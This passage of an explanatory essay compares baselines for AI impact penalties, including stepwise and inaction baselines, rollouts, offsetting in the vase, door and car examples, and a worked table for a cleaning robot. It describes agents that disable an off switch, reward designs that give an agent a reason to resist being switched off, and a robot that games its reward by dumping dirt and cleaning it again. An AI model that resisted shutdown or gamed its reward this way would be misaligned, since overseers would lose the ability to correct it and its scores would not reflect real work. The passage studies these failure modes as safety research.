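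One of Turner and colleagues' grids, which has an off switch, shows how much difference rollouts can make. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose a reward function pays 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Under this function, the agent can collect 250 points if it disables the switch at once and 249 if it waits a step first, so without rollouts the deviation is only 1. In a rollout where the agent keeps doing nothing, it shuts down, and the deviation is close to 250. The agent disabled the switch when their method was run without rollouts, but left it alone when rollouts were included.

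Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout doesn't let the agent finish what it has started. A robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing in the simulation, so the penalty includes a fall the robot would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that rollouts leave a deeper problem unsolved. In the paper's example, an agent opens the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes the agent's own action, but anyone would want the agent to do it.

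With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent is going to close the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing more. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it could even add one, since saving the vase would be another deviation under a measure that counts gains. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

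*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (a 2020 forum post under Krakovna's username, Vika) gives a more serious example. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving by default. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and then has no further reason to brake.

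Krakovna and colleagues' own method in 2020 rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state. If the agent would need n steps to reach it, and a reference agent that had done nothing since the start would need n′, the task contributes

γ^max(n, n′)

to the reward, which averages over all the tasks. An agent that breaks a vase loses the contribution from every task that needs the vase. If the vase would have broken anyway, those tasks contribute nothing whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to interfere. In a world without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

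The method therefore also brings back the conveyor belt problem. One possible future task is to reach a state in which the vase is broken. The reference agent is already in such a state, while an agent that has rescued the vase is several steps away and can close this gap by putting the vase back on the belt.

An exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference in the four grids where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. A version that used a neural network was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. None of these grids included a door to close or a rescue to undo, so the experiments did not test useful offsetting, and the case for it rests on the examples.

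### Which changes to undo

Turner and colleagues wanted to prevent offsetting altogether. They argued that an agent shouldn't be able to lower its penalty artificially, for instance by building a car and immediately taking it apart. Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that whether offsetting is acceptable depends on whether the effect is part of the objective. An agent whose task is to rescue a vase should leave it intact, but an agent that opens a door only to get to the shop may close it again. Lindner and colleagues made the same distinction into a test, under which an agent may undo what was instrumental to the task but not what follows from completing it.

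The test gives the right answer in both examples, but applying it requires knowing the task as well as the state of the world. If the owner had asked the agent to air the house, the open door would be the result of the task, and closing it straight away would be a failure, even though the door and the wind would be the same. Any baseline that allows the right kind of offsetting therefore needs information about the task.

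Krakovna and colleagues would supply this information through the reward. They keep the inaction baseline but give the agent one point for every step the vase is intact, instead of 50 points for rescuing it. The agent would then lose its future points by putting the vase back, so it keeps the vase safe as long as the penalty is below 1 point per step. Russell and Norvig's remedy for the vacuum cleaner works the same way, but rewards a clean square instead of an intact vase.

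Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Second, some tasks have no final state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps earning points after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The third objection seems the most serious, because it applies even when the designer has described the task perfectly. The second matters less for cleaning, where the owner can reward the state of the floor at every step.

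They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to separate the two kinds of effect. The agent must not undo anything that the goal state causes, but it may undo everything else. Reaching the shop doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it. They ran no experiment and leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

Vika's post suggests a simpler compromise of restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline has the vase already off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent going to the shop earns nothing until it arrives, so its baseline still has the door closed and it has a reason to shut the door. This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and given only for completing the task. A bonus for each step towards the shop would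 restart the baseline just after the agent opened the door, so it would have no reason to shut it.

In a reply under the post, Turner also suggested training a simple policy to represent normal behaviour and using it as the default in place of doing nothing. Such a default might brake at red lights. But the designer would then have to decide what normal behaviour is, a decision that impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

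Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, focus on timing. They think short-term offsetting is often desirable and otherwise may do little harm, whereas undoing old changes can be dangerous because other people have come to rely on them. They suggest comparing a whole plan with inaction over a limited period, which allows offsetting only within that period. The danger of undoing old changes is a good reason not to use an inaction baseline for years. But timing is a poor guide to which changes the agent should undo. The agent in the Vase grid reverses its rescue within seconds, and the vase is permanently lost.

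Stuart Armstrong argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that the stepwise baseline can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time, so that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do in future, as attainable utility does, rather than to restarting the baseline at every step. An agent can lower such a penalty by limiting what it can do later.

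Researchers still use the stepwise baseline despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it to avoid penalizing the agent several times for one action.

Developers face the same choice when they check the actions of office assistants. Suppose a user asks a model to cancel one meeting, and it cancels the whole series by mistake and then restores the other meetings. Under the step-by-step check in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the mistaken cancellation still counts as a violation. That is reasonable for an evaluation, because people may already have received the cancellation notices. But a training reward based on this check would not encourage the model to repair its mistakes.

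### Two reasons to dump the dirt

A vase breaks only once, so the agent in the Vase grid can't rescue it again for another reward. But if a cleaning robot earns a point for each cleaning and the penalty uses the inaction baseline, dumping the dirt back out both stops the penalty and lets the robot earn another point by cleaning it up again.

Suppose there is one dirty square and a shift of 100 steps. Cleaning and dumping take one step each, and nobody else touches the floor. As in the earlier example with discounted relative reachability, the deviation between a clean square and a dirty one is 0.005 in either direction. With β = 150, the penalty for each deviation is 0.75 points. The honest robot cleans once and rests. The offsetting robot cleans, dumps the dirt and rests, and the cycling robot cleans and dumps 50 times.

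| Reward and baseline | Idle | Honest | Offsetting | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per cleaning, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Per cleaning, stepwise | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −25 |
| Per cleaning, inaction | 0 | −74 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Per cleaning, inaction, restarted after each reward | 0 | 0.25 | −74 | 11.75 |
| Net change, inaction | 0 | −74 | −0.75 | −37.5 |
| Per step with a clean square, inaction | 0 | 25 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

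This β makes honest cleaning the best choice with the stepwise baseline, but with the inaction baseline it makes cycling the best choice and honest cleaning by far the worst. If the robot leaves the square clean for two steps, it loses 1.5 points to the penalty. If it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, it earns 1 point and loses only 0.75. Each cycle therefore leaves it 1.75 points better off than resting on a clean floor. Without the penalty, the advantage would be only the 1 point earned for cleaning again.

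No other value of β fixes this. Cycling scores highest when β is below 200, and leaving the dirt in place scores highest when it is above 200. A robot that leaves the floor clean always scores lower than one that puts the dirt back, because it is penalized for the clean floor until the end of the shift. The starting-state baseline would give the same scores, because the floor would stay dirty if the robot did nothing.

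Restarting the baseline after each reward stops the offsetting but not the cycling. Every cleaning earns a reward and so restarts the baseline, even if the robot has just dumped the dirt itself. The robot is therefore penalized only for the one step in each lap when the floor is dirty. The figures include any penalty for each cleaning, applied before the restart. The undiscounted measures that passed the Vase test wouldn't help either, because the scores would be the same as with no penalty.

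Changing the reward works better. If the robot loses a point when it dumps the dirt, it can no longer gain by cleaning and then dumping. With β = 150 it doesn't clean, because it would lose 75 points over the shift for a clean floor and earn only one for cleaning it. If β were below 2, it would clean and stop. Giving the robot a point for every step with a clean square makes cleaning and leaving it clean the best choice for any β below 200, but it also gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off, which worried Lindner and colleagues.
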